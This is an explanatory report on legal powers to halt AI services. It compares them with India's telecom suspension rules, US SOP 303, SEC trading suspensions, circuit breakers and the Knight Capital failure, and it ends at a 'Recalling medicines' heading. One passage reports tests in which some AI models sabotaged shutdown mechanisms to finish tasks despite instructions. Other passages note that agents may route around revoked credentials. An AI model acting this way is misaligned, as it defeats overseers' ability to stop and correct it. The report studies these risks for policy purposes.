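# Government powers to order AI services halted, and whether AI systems can comply

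## What a halt order contains and what an AI service is made of

A halt order is a legally binding instruction from a public authority to stop or restrict a service, temporarily or permanently. Governments have long held such powers over telephone networks, stock markets and medicines, and several have now written or proposed similar ones for artificial intelligence. The older powers mostly apply to things with clear boundaries, and two American orders issued less than a year apart show how much that matters.

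In September 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, froze trading in QMMM Holdings, a digital marketing company. Promoters on social media had helped push its shares up by nearly 1,000% in under three weeks, according to Bloomberg's *SEC Foreign Firm Suspension Blitz Spurs Monthslong Trading Halts* (2026). The scope of the freeze was clear, because an SEC suspension stops trading in one security on all trading platforms. A suspension can last up to ten business days, according to the SEC's *Investor Bulletin* on the subject. The bulletin says that a share listed on an exchange trades again as soon as the suspension ends, while dealers in an over-the-counter share must first review current information about the company. But the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq have followed some of these freezes with indefinite halts of their own.

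On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered the AI developer Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, by any foreign national, inside or outside the country. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced that the company would disable both models for all customers, and described the affected product as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Oren Perez (2026) explains that Anthropic cut off all customers because it could not sort its users by nationality. The company's controls worked on whole models rather than on categories of users.

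### Three meanings of "kill switch"

In public debate, the phrase "kill switch" covers a legal power to order a halt, a duty to maintain the ability to halt, and the mechanism that does the halting, without distinguishing them. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July, puts the power and the duty in separate subsections. Companies already sell some halting mechanisms. MuleSoft, a subsidiary of the software company Salesforce, sells Agent Kill Switch, which blocks the credentials an AI agent needs. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that an operator can use it on a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account. Fortune (2026) watched the software company ServiceNow demonstrate a similar button, which revoked an agent's permissions and traced its actions across the systems it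 had touched but, like MuleSoft's product, does not switch off a model.

Any of the three can exist without the others. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a "stop" button or a similar procedure, but Perez finds that no public authority has the power to use it. In June 2026 the US government issued an order that no existing mechanism matched. Some companies want the mechanism whatever the law requires. Monique Bhargava, a lawyer at Reed Smith, told the trade publication TechTarget that businesses are asking AI vendors for stop rights in their contracts because they have no direct access to the vendors' systems (*AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*).

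Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and corporate policies on AI and found a binding requirement to stop in only seven. That count includes rules that require a company to stop on its own judgment, without an order. A company under such a rule may act sooner than a regulator could, but the rule leaves the company to decide whether the danger is real.

### The eight parts of a halt order

Eight parts are enough to describe any halt power. The examples below come from different regimes because few regimes specify all eight.

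| Part | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The facts that must exist, or that the authority must reasonably believe, before it may act | South Korea: imminent harm to people's lives or bodies (Perez) |
| Decision-maker | The official or body that may give the order | Vietnam: the competent state agency (Perez) |
| Addressee | The person or company that the order binds | EU: the provider of a general-purpose model (Perez) |
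| Scope | What exactly must stop: which model, version, capability, account, place or group of users | US shares: one security, on every platform (SEC) |
| Deadline | How long the addressee has to comply | EU: at most fifteen working days for a risky system that breaks the rules (Perez) |
| Verification | The evidence, beyond the addressee's word, that the activity has stopped | US bill: audit, telemetry or on-site inspection (U.S. House of Representatives) |
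| Review | Who may challenge the order, how soon, and whether it stays in force meanwhile | US bill: a petition within 48 hours, with the order still in force (U.S. House of Representatives) |
| End or restart | When the order lapses, or who may allow the service back and on what evidence | US shares: ten business days at most (SEC) |

These parts constrain one another. A narrow scope is useful only if the addressee can separate the covered activity from the rest, and a short deadline leaves no time to build the controls for doing so. A company that lacks those controls must then either stop more than the order requires or break the law. AI law addresses the last part least. Perez found no instrument that settles who may authorise a return to service, or on what evidence.

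An order's scope and how it ends also determine whether it is legally a suspension, a withdrawal or a recall. A suspension stops a service temporarily, a withdrawal stops further supply, and a recall retrieves or disables what the company has already supplied. The EU's definition of a recall covers both returning a system to the provider and "disabling the use" of it. Anthropic objected in June to "recalling" a commercial model, but by these definitions the episode was a suspension, and access was fully restored on 1 July.

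The distinction matters little for a model that runs on the provider's own servers, because customers never receive a copy and the same technical step carries out all three. It becomes important once a developer has released a model's weights, the stored numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone with a copy can run it. Withdrawal then ends the downloads but leaves every existing copy working, and a recall has to reach computers that the developer does not control and may not know about.

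### The layers of an AI service

Suppose a wholesaler uses an AI agent to check and pay its suppliers' invoices. The agent works in many steps, using the wholesaler's email, accounts and bank. The finance department sees one piece of software, but several companies run parts of it. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) divides a model sold as a cloud service into five layers, from the supply of the model to the use of its output. To analyse how a service can be halted, it helps to divide the customer's end further.

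| Layer | What it does | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Make up the trained model | The developer, and anyone else who holds a copy |
| Inference servers | Run the model to produce outputs, for many customers at once | The provider, or a cloud company that hosts the model |
| Programming interface | Identifies callers, enforces usage limits and content rules, and meters use | The provider, sometimes with a reseller in between |
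| Product | Gives people a chatbot or business application through which to use the model | The provider or another software company |
| Agent software | Breaks the job into steps, sends them to the model and acts on the replies | The deployer (here the wholesaler) or its software supplier |
| Tools and credentials | Let the agent read email, change records or make payments | The deployer grants access; outside companies run many of the tools |
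| The deployer's own systems | Hold the accounts, stock records and procedures that depend on the agent's work | The deployer |

Beneath all of these lie processors, data centres and electricity, with owners of their own.

The boundary between the model and the agent software matters most for halting. A model that "sends an email" only produces a request to send one. Perez points out that the program holding the email account does the sending, and that this program is conventional software. Revoking a credential, closing an account or cutting a connection will stop the sending, whatever the model produces. The hard part is finding every credential. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a main agent that hands parts of a job to sub-agents, which may have their own memories and credentials. If the wholesaler revokes the main agent's key to the bank, a sub-agent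 may still hold another key.

The table shows the usual arrangement, but there are others. Zhou and colleagues note that banks, hospitals and governments often have the weights run in an environment that the customer controls or audits. An order addressed to the developer alone might not stop such a copy. A customer who buys through a reseller cannot verify which model is answering without additional mechanisms, so a deployer ordered to stop using a particular model might not know whether it is using it. According to *Signals in the Noise* (2026), an agent that calls a provider's interface can run from a consumer laptop, while one that runs its own weights needs substantial computing hardware on site. The provider can cut off the first kind of agent by closing an account, but it cannot stop the second kind that way.

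### Stopping the model, the tools or the hardware

Because different companies control the layers, "stop the AI" can mean quite different acts. Consider the invoice agent halfway through a batch of payments.

If the provider stops the model, the agent receives no further output, and neither do the model's other customers. The agent's program keeps running, though, and payment instructions it has already sent may still go through. The program may even switch to another model. *LLMoxie* (2026), a system for scientific software development, routes requests through a gateway that can switch between model suppliers without any change to the application. With a similar set-up, a model outside the order's scope could continue paying the invoices. Whether this counts as evasion or a sensible fallback depends on whether the authority wanted to stop the model or the activity.

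If the wholesaler or its bank revokes the payment credential instead, the model keeps serving everyone else. A regulator worried about one misbehaving agent would usually prefer this much narrower step, but it does nothing about a model that is dangerous whoever uses it. The agent may also get around the revocation. *AI Runtime Infrastructure* (2026) lists retry, reroute and rollback alongside stop among the control signals in an agent's software, and a program built to recover from failures may treat a blocked tool as one more failure. Perez warns that it may try again, substitute another tool or send the task through a different channel.

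Disconnecting the hardware is the least selective of the three. It stops everything running on those machines, which may include much that the order doesn't cover, because providers process different customers' requests together on shared processors. It may also miss part of its target, because powerful systems run across many computers. Axios reports that there is "no single plug to pull". A sudden loss of power can also corrupt the logs that investigators would need. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed in 2024 that AI chips should run only with a valid licence, so that withholding the licence would stop them. Perez found no AI law in force as of October 2026 that extends to the servers, the processors or the power supply, and none that provides for a halt at several points at once.

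None of these acts reverses a payment that has cleared or recalls an email that a supplier has read. Someone has to go through the wholesaler's accounts to find out which invoices the agent paid, which it only checked, and which it never opened.

### Why telephones, markets and medicines

Perez draws lessons about stopping from escalators, chemical plants and railways, which are good guides to the mechanics. Telephone networks, share trading and medicines are closer to AI services in another way, because a public authority orders private companies to stop supplying something many other people rely on. Each also isolates one of the problems that AI services combine.

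A government that cuts a mobile network to keep one group from organising also cuts off people trying to call an ambulance. A regulator that orders a widely used AI model halted risks similar collateral harm, because hospitals, software firms and students all use it through the same interface.

When a market halts trading, some orders are unfilled and some agreed trades have not settled, so exchanges and clearing houses need rules for which of these stand. An AI agent that is halted can also leave work half-completed, but there are usually no rules for which parts of it stand, and the unfinished steps may be spread across several companies' systems.

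A developer that has published its model's weights is in a similar position to a drug maker recalling a medicine. Closing the factory doesn't remove the packets already in pharmacies and homes, so the recall depends on knowing where they went. Unlike pills, weights can also be copied by anyone who obtains them.

An AI service could itself interfere with a halt, a problem regulators have not faced with telephone networks, shares or medicines. In controlled tests that Perez reviews, some AI models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, even when explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown. The tests used contrived situations and do not show how often this would happen in ordinary use.

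## Cutting off telephone and internet service

India has unusually detailed rules for suspending telephone and internet service, and its governments suspend it often. In 2022 the digital rights group Access Now recorded 84 internet suspensions there, more than in any other country, according to the legal education site iPleaders. The United States has a much shorter procedure for mobile networks and keeps part of it secret. But the U.S. procedure covers how a phone company can tell that a shutdown order is genuine, which the Indian rules largely omit.

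### India's suspension rules

The power comes from the Telecommunications Act 2023 (The Gazette of India, 2024). The central government or a state government may suspend a service during a public emergency or in the interest of public safety. The government must also be satisfied that suspension is "necessary or expedient" for one of several purposes, such as national defence, public order or preventing incitement to crime. The Act allows very narrow orders, which may apply to one class of service, to the traffic of particular people or equipment, or to messages on a particular subject. It also bans equipment that blocks telecommunications unless the central government permits it, so a state government that wants to shut down a network will normally have to order the phone companies to do it.

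The Gazette of India's *Temporary Suspension of Services Rules, 2024* (2024) sets out the procedure. Normally, only the Union Home Secretary may sign an order for the central government, and only the home secretary who heads a state's home department may sign one for that state. If "unavoidable circumstances" make that impractical, an authorised official ranked joint secretary to the central government or higher may sign instead. The relevant home secretary must confirm the order within 24 hours, or it lapses.

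Before issuing an order, the person signing it must consider whether any other reasonable means would achieve its purpose. The order must state the reasons for the suspension, the area and type of service affected, and a duration of no more than fifteen days. The government must also publish the order. In *Any order suspending telecom services must be public*, Agrawal (2024) reported that this requirement was new.

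Each operator must designate a "nodal officer" for every service area, state or union territory to receive suspension orders and carry them out. A police officer of at least the rank of superintendent sends the order, in writing or by secure electronic message. An AI company could easily copy this arrangement, which saves a hurried official from having to find the right person at the operator. But the rules don't specify how the nodal officer should check that a message is genuine, set no deadline for the operator to comply, and require no evidence that the service has stopped.

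Review is quick but not independent. A copy of the order must reach a review committee within 24 hours, and the committee must meet within five days of the order, so a shutdown of a day or two can end before it meets. The committee may set the order aside. The central committee consists of the Cabinet Secretary, India's most senior civil servant, and the secretaries for legal affairs and telecommunications. State committees have a similar membership, and their rules exclude the home secretary, who may have signed the order. No judge sits on any of these committees.

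The rules leave two ways around the fifteen-day limit. They do not prevent a government from issuing a new order when the old one expires, so a series of short suspensions could last for months. The central government also has the power, under section 21 of the Act, to suspend any or all telecommunication services for national security, friendly relations with other countries or war. The suspension rules do not cover section 21, and the section sets no maximum duration. Anyone who wilfully disobeys a measure under section 21 risks up to three years in prison.

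The suspension rules are still current, as far as the official record shows. India Code's *The Telecommunications Act, 2023*, the government's list of rules under the Act, includes 2025 amendments to the rules on interception and cyber security, but none to those on suspension.

### Anuradha Bhasin and the limits on a shutdown

Several of these safeguards follow a case about Jammu and Kashmir, where the government shut down communications in August 2019. Anuradha Bhasin, a journalist who could not publish her newspaper without the internet, challenged the shutdown in the Supreme Court. In January 2020, the court ruled that a government may cut off the internet completely if the shutdown is necessary, proportionate and not permanent, according to Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *Anuradha Bhasin v Union of India & Ors* (2020).

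The Supreme Court of India (2020) explains when a restriction on a right is proportionate. The restriction must have a legitimate goal and be a suitable way of pursuing it. There must be no less restrictive measure that would be equally effective. The restriction must also not have a disproportionate effect on the people whose rights it limits.

The main difficulty is the phrase "equally effective". Cutting off a whole region will usually stop more messages than blocking a few accounts or websites, so a government can defend almost any shutdown by arguing that a narrower measure would let something through. The court described this weakness in the German version of the test, and the opposite one in the Canadian version, under which a slightly milder alternative could defeat almost any policy. Indian law moderates the German test with a proposal by the legal scholar David Bilchitz. Under his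 proposal, a judge lists the feasible alternatives, keeps those that would achieve the goal "in a real and substantial manner", and weighs how well each would work against how far it would limit people's rights. A government therefore can't dismiss a narrower measure just because it is a little less effective.

The judgment's headnote, in the National Digital Library of India, applies the principle to shutdowns by requiring a restriction to fit the territory affected, the stage and urgency of the emergency, and the time needed. The "Temporary Suspension" rules then in force set no time limit and did not require periodic review. The Wire's *SC Judgment Kashmir Internet Shutdown Why It Falls Short of Expectations* reports that the court allowed only temporary suspensions that lasted no longer than necessary. The court required the review committee to look at each order again within seven working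 days of its previous review. It also told the authorities to publish their orders so that the people affected could challenge them, according to Legal Service India.

The ruling did much less for the people who were offline at the time. Mukhopadhyay and Gupta (2020), in *Jammu & Kashmir Internet Restrictions Cases*, credit the court with endorsing sound principles, but point out that it gave no immediate relief to the region's 12.5 million people. They call the shutdown the longest any democracy had imposed. The court told the authorities to review their own orders, and did not restore service itself. In May 2020 the Supreme Court of India (2020) heard another case about the region, because the authorities were limiting mobile internet to 2G speed and three petitioners wanted 4G restored.

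Indian authorities have also repeatedly broken the rules on shutdowns. Individual officials have little reason to be careful, because section 51 of the 2023 Act protects them from legal proceedings over anything they do under it in good faith. A court can still strike down an order, but by then the shutdown may have ended, and the ruling cannot restore the days people spent offline. Halting an AI service that many businesses depend on would raise the same problem. A right of review is much more useful if it can take effect during the halt.

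### How a US carrier knows that an order is real

After the July 2005 bombings on London's transport system, US authorities feared similar attacks in New York. They had mobile service shut off in the Lincoln, Holland, Queens and Brooklyn Battery tunnels without telling the phone companies or the public beforehand. Fordham IPLJ's *The FOIA Fight for SOP 303* (2015) reports that the shutdown lasted almost two weeks. *Termination of Cellular Networks During Emergency Situations*, by the president's telecommunications advisory committee (NSTAC), reports that it caused disorder for both government and industry at a time when people most needed to communicate.

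The committee recommended a process that would let the government "speak with one voice" and give carriers decisions that the government had authenticated. Federal officials approved one in March 2006, under the name Standard Operating Procedure 303, or SOP 303. It can apply to a single tunnel or bridge, or to an entire metropolitan area. As NSTAC describes it, the process works as follows:

1. A state's homeland security adviser, that adviser's deputy for the purpose, or the operations centre of the Department of Homeland Security decides that a shutdown is needed.
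2. The request goes to the National Coordinating Center, a federal office that works with the telecommunications industry. The centre authenticates it and asks the requester a fixed series of questions to test whether the shutdown is necessary.
3. The centre notifies the carriers in the affected area, which shut down their networks.
4. When the shutdown is no longer needed, the centre runs a similar process to restore service.

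The centre helps carriers because they only have to recognise one office. Without it, a network engineer might get a call during an emergency from any of dozens of state officials, and would have to decide on the spot whether the caller was real and had the authority to give the order. Including restoration also matters, because a carrier needs to be just as sure that an order to restore service is genuine.

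The government has fought a long court case over the risk of impostors. In 2012 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) asked the Department of Homeland Security for the text of SOP 303. The department first said it could not find any such records, then found the document and withheld most of it. Boasberg (2013), in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. Department of Homeland Security*, ordered its release, but an appeals court reversed that decision in 2015. According to the Department of Justice's summary of the appeal, *Elec. Privacy Info. Center v. DHS* (2015), the government argued that publication would help "bad actors" copy the verification methods and impersonate the officials involved, who could then shut networks down or reactivate them. The department released a somewhat fuller version in July 2015, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2016.

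The worry about forged orders is reasonable, and it would apply to AI services as well. A forged halt order would be an easy way to take a competitor's or a hospital's software offline, and a forged restart order could bring back a dangerous model. Secrecy offers some protection, but it also keeps the public from seeing the questions that officials must answer before they cut people off. Digital signatures would ease this conflict between security and openness, because everyone can know how a signature works without being able to forge one, as long as the signing key stays secret.

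Little is known about how well SOP 303 works. Early reports that officials had used it after the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing were false, according to Vice's *Homeland Security Must Disclose When It Can Shut Down Cell Phone Networks*.

### The San Francisco shutdown and the president's powers

The American debate about shutdowns intensified in August 2011, when Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART), which runs San Francisco's regional railway, cut mobile service to prevent a second protest over a fatal shooting by one of its officers. The officer had shot Charles Hill, a homeless man, in July, and the first protest had disrupted several stations without injuring anyone. EPIC reports that BART officials shut off all mobile service in four stations for three hours, so nobody on the platforms could make a call or send a message, whether or not they were involved in the protest.

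The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates US carriers, then opened an inquiry into interruptions of wireless service. Bankston (2012) described how his organisation, the civil liberties group Center for Democracy and Technology, and its allies used the inquiry to attack SOP 303 as "flatly unconstitutional". They argued that shutting down a network raises serious free speech problems under the First Amendment. The coordinating centre's questions do provide a check under SOP 303, but the centre is another part of the government, much like the review committees in India.

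The president has a broader power under section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934. After proclaiming a war, a threat of war, a public peril or another national emergency, the president may close radio stations or let a federal agency take control of them. The president can do the same to wired networks only during a war or the threat of one. Mobile phone masts are radio stations, so the president could shut them down in an emergency well short of war. Unlike India's suspension rules, section 706 provides for compensation when the government takes over a network. But it is a poor model for a halt order in other ways, because it sets no time limit like India's fifteen days and does not require the government to publish an order's area and reasons. According to EPIC, the White House asserted in 2011 that two of its own offices had legal authority to control private communications systems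 in wartime and other national emergencies.

### What an operator can separate

Under the proportionality test, the question is whether a narrower measure would do. The test only helps if the operator can carry out such a measure, and a phone network operator has several ways to do so.

| What the order singles out | What the operator can do | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| An area | Switch off or restrict the cells that serve it | Radio signals ignore boundaries, so neighbours lose service too |
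| Mobile data | Block internet connections and leave ordinary calls and texts working | Payments, maps and messaging apps stop for everyone |
| Fast mobile data | Hold connections to 2G speed | Simple messages get through, but video and many modern apps barely work |
| Particular people | Block their SIM cards or handsets | The operator must know who they are, and they can borrow another phone |
| A particular subject | Block known websites | Encryption hides the subject of most private messages |

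The Indian Act allows orders of all these kinds, but the 2024 rules only require an order to specify an area and a type of service, which are also what a network can distinguish most reliably. An order about a particular subject is nearly impossible to carry out exactly, because the operator can't read most of the messages. It would have to block too little or far too much, the same choice that Anthropic faced in June 2026.

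A partial restriction that looks modest in an order can also stop most of what people use the service for. In Jammu and Kashmir, people could get online at 2G speed, but the petitioners still went to the Supreme Court over the difference between 2G and 4G.

Emergency calls are the most serious loss. A mobile network can block ordinary traffic and still carry emergency calls, but only if its transmitters stay on. If an operator switches off a cell, a phone may still reach the emergency services through another operator's network. That is impossible if the order covers every operator, as it must to stop people communicating or to prevent someone from setting off a bomb by phone. In the San Francisco stations, anyone helping a passenger who collapsed on the platform would have had to find a member of staff or a landline.

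The Indian suspension rules do not exempt emergency calls. The 2023 Act lets a government give priority to messages from people responding to an emergency, but this doesn't help an ambulance crew if the person who needs them can't call.

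## Stopping trading in financial markets

A regulator can order a halt to trading, a fall in prices can trigger one automatically, and a trading firm can shut off its own systems. Stock exchanges have automated much more of the halting process than phone companies have, and they know to the second when trading stopped in the March 2020 crash.

### Suspension by the regulator

Section 12(k) of the Securities Exchange Act lets the SEC suspend trading in a share if "in its opinion the public interest and the protection of investors so require" (U.S. Code, *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*). The SEC does not have to prove fraud or any other breach of securities law first (Securities Lawyer 101, 2026). While the order lasts, brokers, dealers and members of exchanges may not trade the share. The company that issued the share doesn't have to do anything.

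The same section contains two broader powers.

| Power | Condition | Longest duration | President's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend trading in one security | The SEC's opinion that investors and the public interest require it | 10 business days | None |
| Suspend all trading | The same | 90 calendar days | Must tell the SEC that he or she does not disapprove; may end it later |
| Change or restrict anything the SEC regulates | An emergency, such as extreme price swings or a breakdown in settling trades | 10 business days, or 30 calendar days if the emergency continues | May end it |

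Before closing the whole market, the SEC must consult the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the futures regulator, unless the emergency makes that impracticable.

Anyone harmed by the suspension of a single security can file a sworn petition asking the SEC to end it, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Summary suspensions pursuant to Exchange Act Section 12(k)(1)(A)*. They can also go to court, but the court cannot pause the order until a panel of judges has held a hearing and found the SEC's action arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. A ten-day suspension may well be over by then, so the time limit is a company's main protection. Exchanges can remove that protection by imposing their own indefinite halts, as Bloomberg reported after the SEC suspended trading in 14 companies based in Asia.

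The scope of an order to stop trading is simple to define for one share but harder for a whole class of shares. Securities Lawyer 101 sets out what a workable rule on shares linked to China's military would have to specify, including which official list of companies counts, whether the rule covers their affiliates, and whether investors may still sell what they own.

### Circuit breakers

Waiting for a regulator to halt trading during a crash could take too long. After the crash of October 1987, US exchanges adopted "circuit breakers", rules that halt trading in all shares when an index falls by a set amount. The current rules measure the fall in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, from the previous day's close. A fall of 7% (Level 1) or 13% (Level 2) stops trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% (Level 3) stops it for the rest of the day. Levels 1 and 2 can each halt trading only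 once a day, and only before 3:25 p.m., so that the market can close normally at 4:00.

Suppose the index closed yesterday at 5,000. Today's thresholds are then 4,650, 4,350 and 4,000. If the index falls to 4,650 at 10:00 a.m., trading stops until 10:15. If it then recovers to 4,700 and drops below 4,650 again, trading continues, because a Level 1 halt can happen only once a day. A fall to 4,350 stops trading for another 15 minutes, unless it is 3:25 p.m. or later. At 4,000 the market closes for the day, whatever the time.

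Single shares have their own limits. The US system sets a band around each share's average price over the previous five minutes (Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues, 2020, *Market impacts of circuit breakers*). The band is usually 5%, 10% or 20% either way, with different limits for very cheap shares. A share with a 5% band and an average price of $100 can trade only between $95 and $105. If its quoted price stays outside the band for 15 seconds, trading in it stops for five minutes. Because the average moves with the price, a share can still fall a long way in a day if it falls slowly.

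The S&P 500 had never reached the 7% threshold before March 2020, when it did so four times in ten days as Covid-19 spread. The times and falls below come from the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which the exchanges wrote with advisers from trading and investment firms.

| Date | Trading halted (Eastern Time) | Reopening began | Lowest point of the day | Close |
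|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | 9:49:13 a.m. | −8.01% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | 9:50:44 a.m. | −9.58% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | 9:45:01 a.m. | −12.18% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | 1:11:17 p.m. | −9.83% | −5.2% |

On each day the exchanges promptly halted more than 9,000 shares and similar securities, along with about 900,000 series of options. About 5,000 options trades still went through after the four halts, and the exchanges cancelled them. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange, which trades futures on the index, was the slowest to stop. It did not receive the automatic messages, so its staff stopped trading by hand when they heard about the halt on a conference call, which took about a minute each time. About 4,400 contracts traded during those delays, and the exchange cancelled none of them.

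### Why exchanges could automate the halt

The value of the S&P 500, which anyone can check, triggers market-wide trading halts. The company that calculates the index publishes a new value every second, and a central data processor compares it with the day's thresholds. When the index crosses one, the processor sends a standard message, and each exchange then sends a halt message for every share it lists. Nobody has to judge how serious the fall is or whether the message is genuine. The New York Stock Exchange's group of exchanges stops trading all securities as soon as it receives the processor's message, according to the CTA Plan's *SIP Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Overview* (2020).

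There are also few enough trading venues to coordinate. On all four days that trading was halted in March 2020, the New York Stock Exchange opened a conference call with the other exchanges, regulators and clearing houses before the index had fallen 7%, and kept it open until every share was trading again. They all worked from the same clock, and on 18 March two competing exchange groups separately told their customers that trading would resume at 13:11:17.

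The exchanges also practise halts in tests that the data processors run four times a year, and each exchange must join at least two. Preparations for a 2019 test showed that the exchanges had different plans for reopening on the day after a Level 3 halt, and they agreed on a common procedure in March 2020. According to the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2022), which made the current thresholds permanent, designated trading firms must take part in at least one test a year and report any messages they could not process. The exchanges must also send the SEC an analysis within six months of any market-wide halt.

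Even a numerical trigger needs updating. The first circuit breakers halted trading when the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 companies, fell by a set number of points. A fall of 250 points was a 12% drop in 1988 but only 4.5% by 1996, because share prices had risen. The exchanges raised the thresholds, but in October 1997 the market still closed early after a fall of about 7%, which the industry thought too small to justify closing. The exchanges then switched to percentages and set the first threshold at 10%. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, the market fell 9% and rebounded within minutes without setting off a halt, and the exchanges later lowered the first threshold to 7%.

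AI regulators have no comparable number to watch, so for most dangers that might justify halting a model, an official would have to weigh the evidence, as the SEC does under section 12(k).

### Do halts calm markets?

A trading halt gives investors time to check the news and may bring back buyers who were afraid to trade. But investors who expect a halt may rush to sell before it starts, which pushes prices towards the threshold that triggers it. Economists call this the "magnet effect".

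*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models a market with and without a circuit breaker. In the model, the breaker lowers prices overall and makes them much more volatile near the threshold. Some investors sell early to avoid being trapped in their holdings by a halt, and prices must fall further to attract buyers. The paper also examines trades in S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020. Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* reports that as the market approached a threshold, volatility and trading volume rose and sharp falls became more likely. These results fit the model but are limited evidence for it, because a falling market tends to be volatile anyway and the researchers had no real US market without a breaker for comparison.

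In January 2016 China introduced rules that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The market reached both thresholds on the first day of trading, 4 January. On 7 January it closed only 30 minutes after opening, and the regulator suspended the rules that evening. Wang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, found that the halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed prices from adjusting to new information. The thresholds were probably a large part of the problem because they were close together, and Chen argues that a volatile market like China's needs wider limits than the American one.

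The best evidence against the magnet effect comes from breakers on individual shares. The SEC introduced these for different groups of US shares at different times, so Brogaard and Roshak (2016) could compare shares with and without them. According to Guillaumie and colleagues' summary, the study found no magnet effect, and extreme price moves were rarer and milder in shares with breakers. Traders with better information apparently held back some trades to avoid getting caught in a halt, whereas in Chen's model fear of a halt had the opposite effect.

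Guillaumie and colleagues recorded 8,896 halts on 20 EU trading venues between April and December 2016. For 4,250 of these, they compared the ten minutes before the halt with the ten minutes after it. Prices became less volatile, but the gap between buying and selling prices widened, which made trading more expensive. This is only modest evidence that halts calm markets, because halts start when prices are moving unusually fast, and prices might have settled anyway. They also found that when a share's main exchange halted it, trading nearly dried up on other venues that were still open, because traders were waiting for the main exchange to set a price.

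Keeping the thresholds secret would make it harder for traders to sell just ahead of a halt, but it would also make them less certain about when they will be able to trade. Only about half of the EU venues in the study published their thresholds, and Guillaumie and colleagues found no clear evidence on which approach is better.

Experts disagree about whether the trading halts of March 2020 calmed the market. The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group concluded that they did, and that there was no magnet effect, in which traders rush to sell before an expected halt, at the 7% or 13% thresholds. It noted that the index fell 6.07% on 11 March without reaching 7%, and 12.18% on 16 March without reaching 13%. Two such days are weak evidence, however, and the exchanges were judging their own system. The SEC agreed that the halts had worked mechanically and had not appeared to harm the market,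 but called their effect on volatility inconclusive. Three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, which left too little earlier trading for comparison, and volatility normally falls during the morning.

*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that volatility rose immediately after trading resumed, but that investors bought more of the shares that had fallen furthest. It concluded that the halts helped overall. Chen told Vereckey that the market had shown no obvious signs of dysfunction and would probably have been fine without the halts.

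On balance, there is reasonable evidence for circuit breakers on single shares, but the benefit of halting a whole market is unproven. A tight threshold can clearly backfire in a volatile market.

### Cancelling orders and unwinding positions

A trading firm may also need to stop its own software. In the United States, SEC Rule 15c3-5 requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have controls that block erroneous orders and orders over preset credit or capital limits before they reach the market. The EU's technical standards for algorithmic trading (RTS 6) also require a firm to have "kill functionality", the ability to immediately cancel all the unexecuted orders it has already sent, on every venue it uses.

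Cancelling an order does not undo trades that have already been made. Suppose a faulty program orders 10,000 shares at $50 each, and the firm uses its kill function after buying 6,000 of them. This cancels the order for the other 4,000, but the firm still has to pay $300,000 for the shares it bought, and it will lose money if their price falls.

To sell this position, the firm has to send new orders, so it needs a trading system that still works. Using the kill function can even increase the firm's risk. Many programs buy one share and sell another so that a gain on one offsets a loss on the other, and stopping between the two trades leaves the firm with only one of them. Stopping an AI agent partway through a job can create similar problems.

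### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about 10% of trading in listed US shares. On the morning of 1 August 2012, its software made more than 4 million unwanted trades in about 45 minutes. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains how it happened.

Knight had just updated its order router, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. The update was supposed to replace Power Peg on all eight of the router's servers, but a technician missed one, and nobody checked the work.

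Power Peg had originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg, which would no longer stop once an order was filled. When the market opened, the eighth server began repeatedly sending orders for customers whose orders Knight had already filled. From 212 customer orders, it made trades in 397 million shares of 154 companies, averaging roughly 1,500 trades a second.

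Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent 97 emails that mentioned a Power Peg error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. After the opening, senior staff saw a huge position building in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to anything that could block orders. The account also collected trades from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly work out where the trades were coming from. Their main monitoring tool didn't display the limits, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

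They also had no procedure for halting the router and no clear guidance on when to disconnect it. They tried to find the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. Those servers still had Power Peg on them, so they began to malfunction in the same way as the eighth.

By the time Knight stopped the orders, it had bought about $3.5 billion more stock than it had sold in 80 companies, and sold about $3.15 billion more than it had bought in 74 others. It lost more than $460 million on these positions, about $10 million for each minute the fault lasted. Cancelling unexecuted orders at that point would not have removed any positions. Even early on, cancelling would have helped only if Knight had also stopped the router from sending new orders.

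Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in the first case the SEC (2013) brought under Rule 15c3-5. The SEC found that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the episode.

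## Recalling medicines

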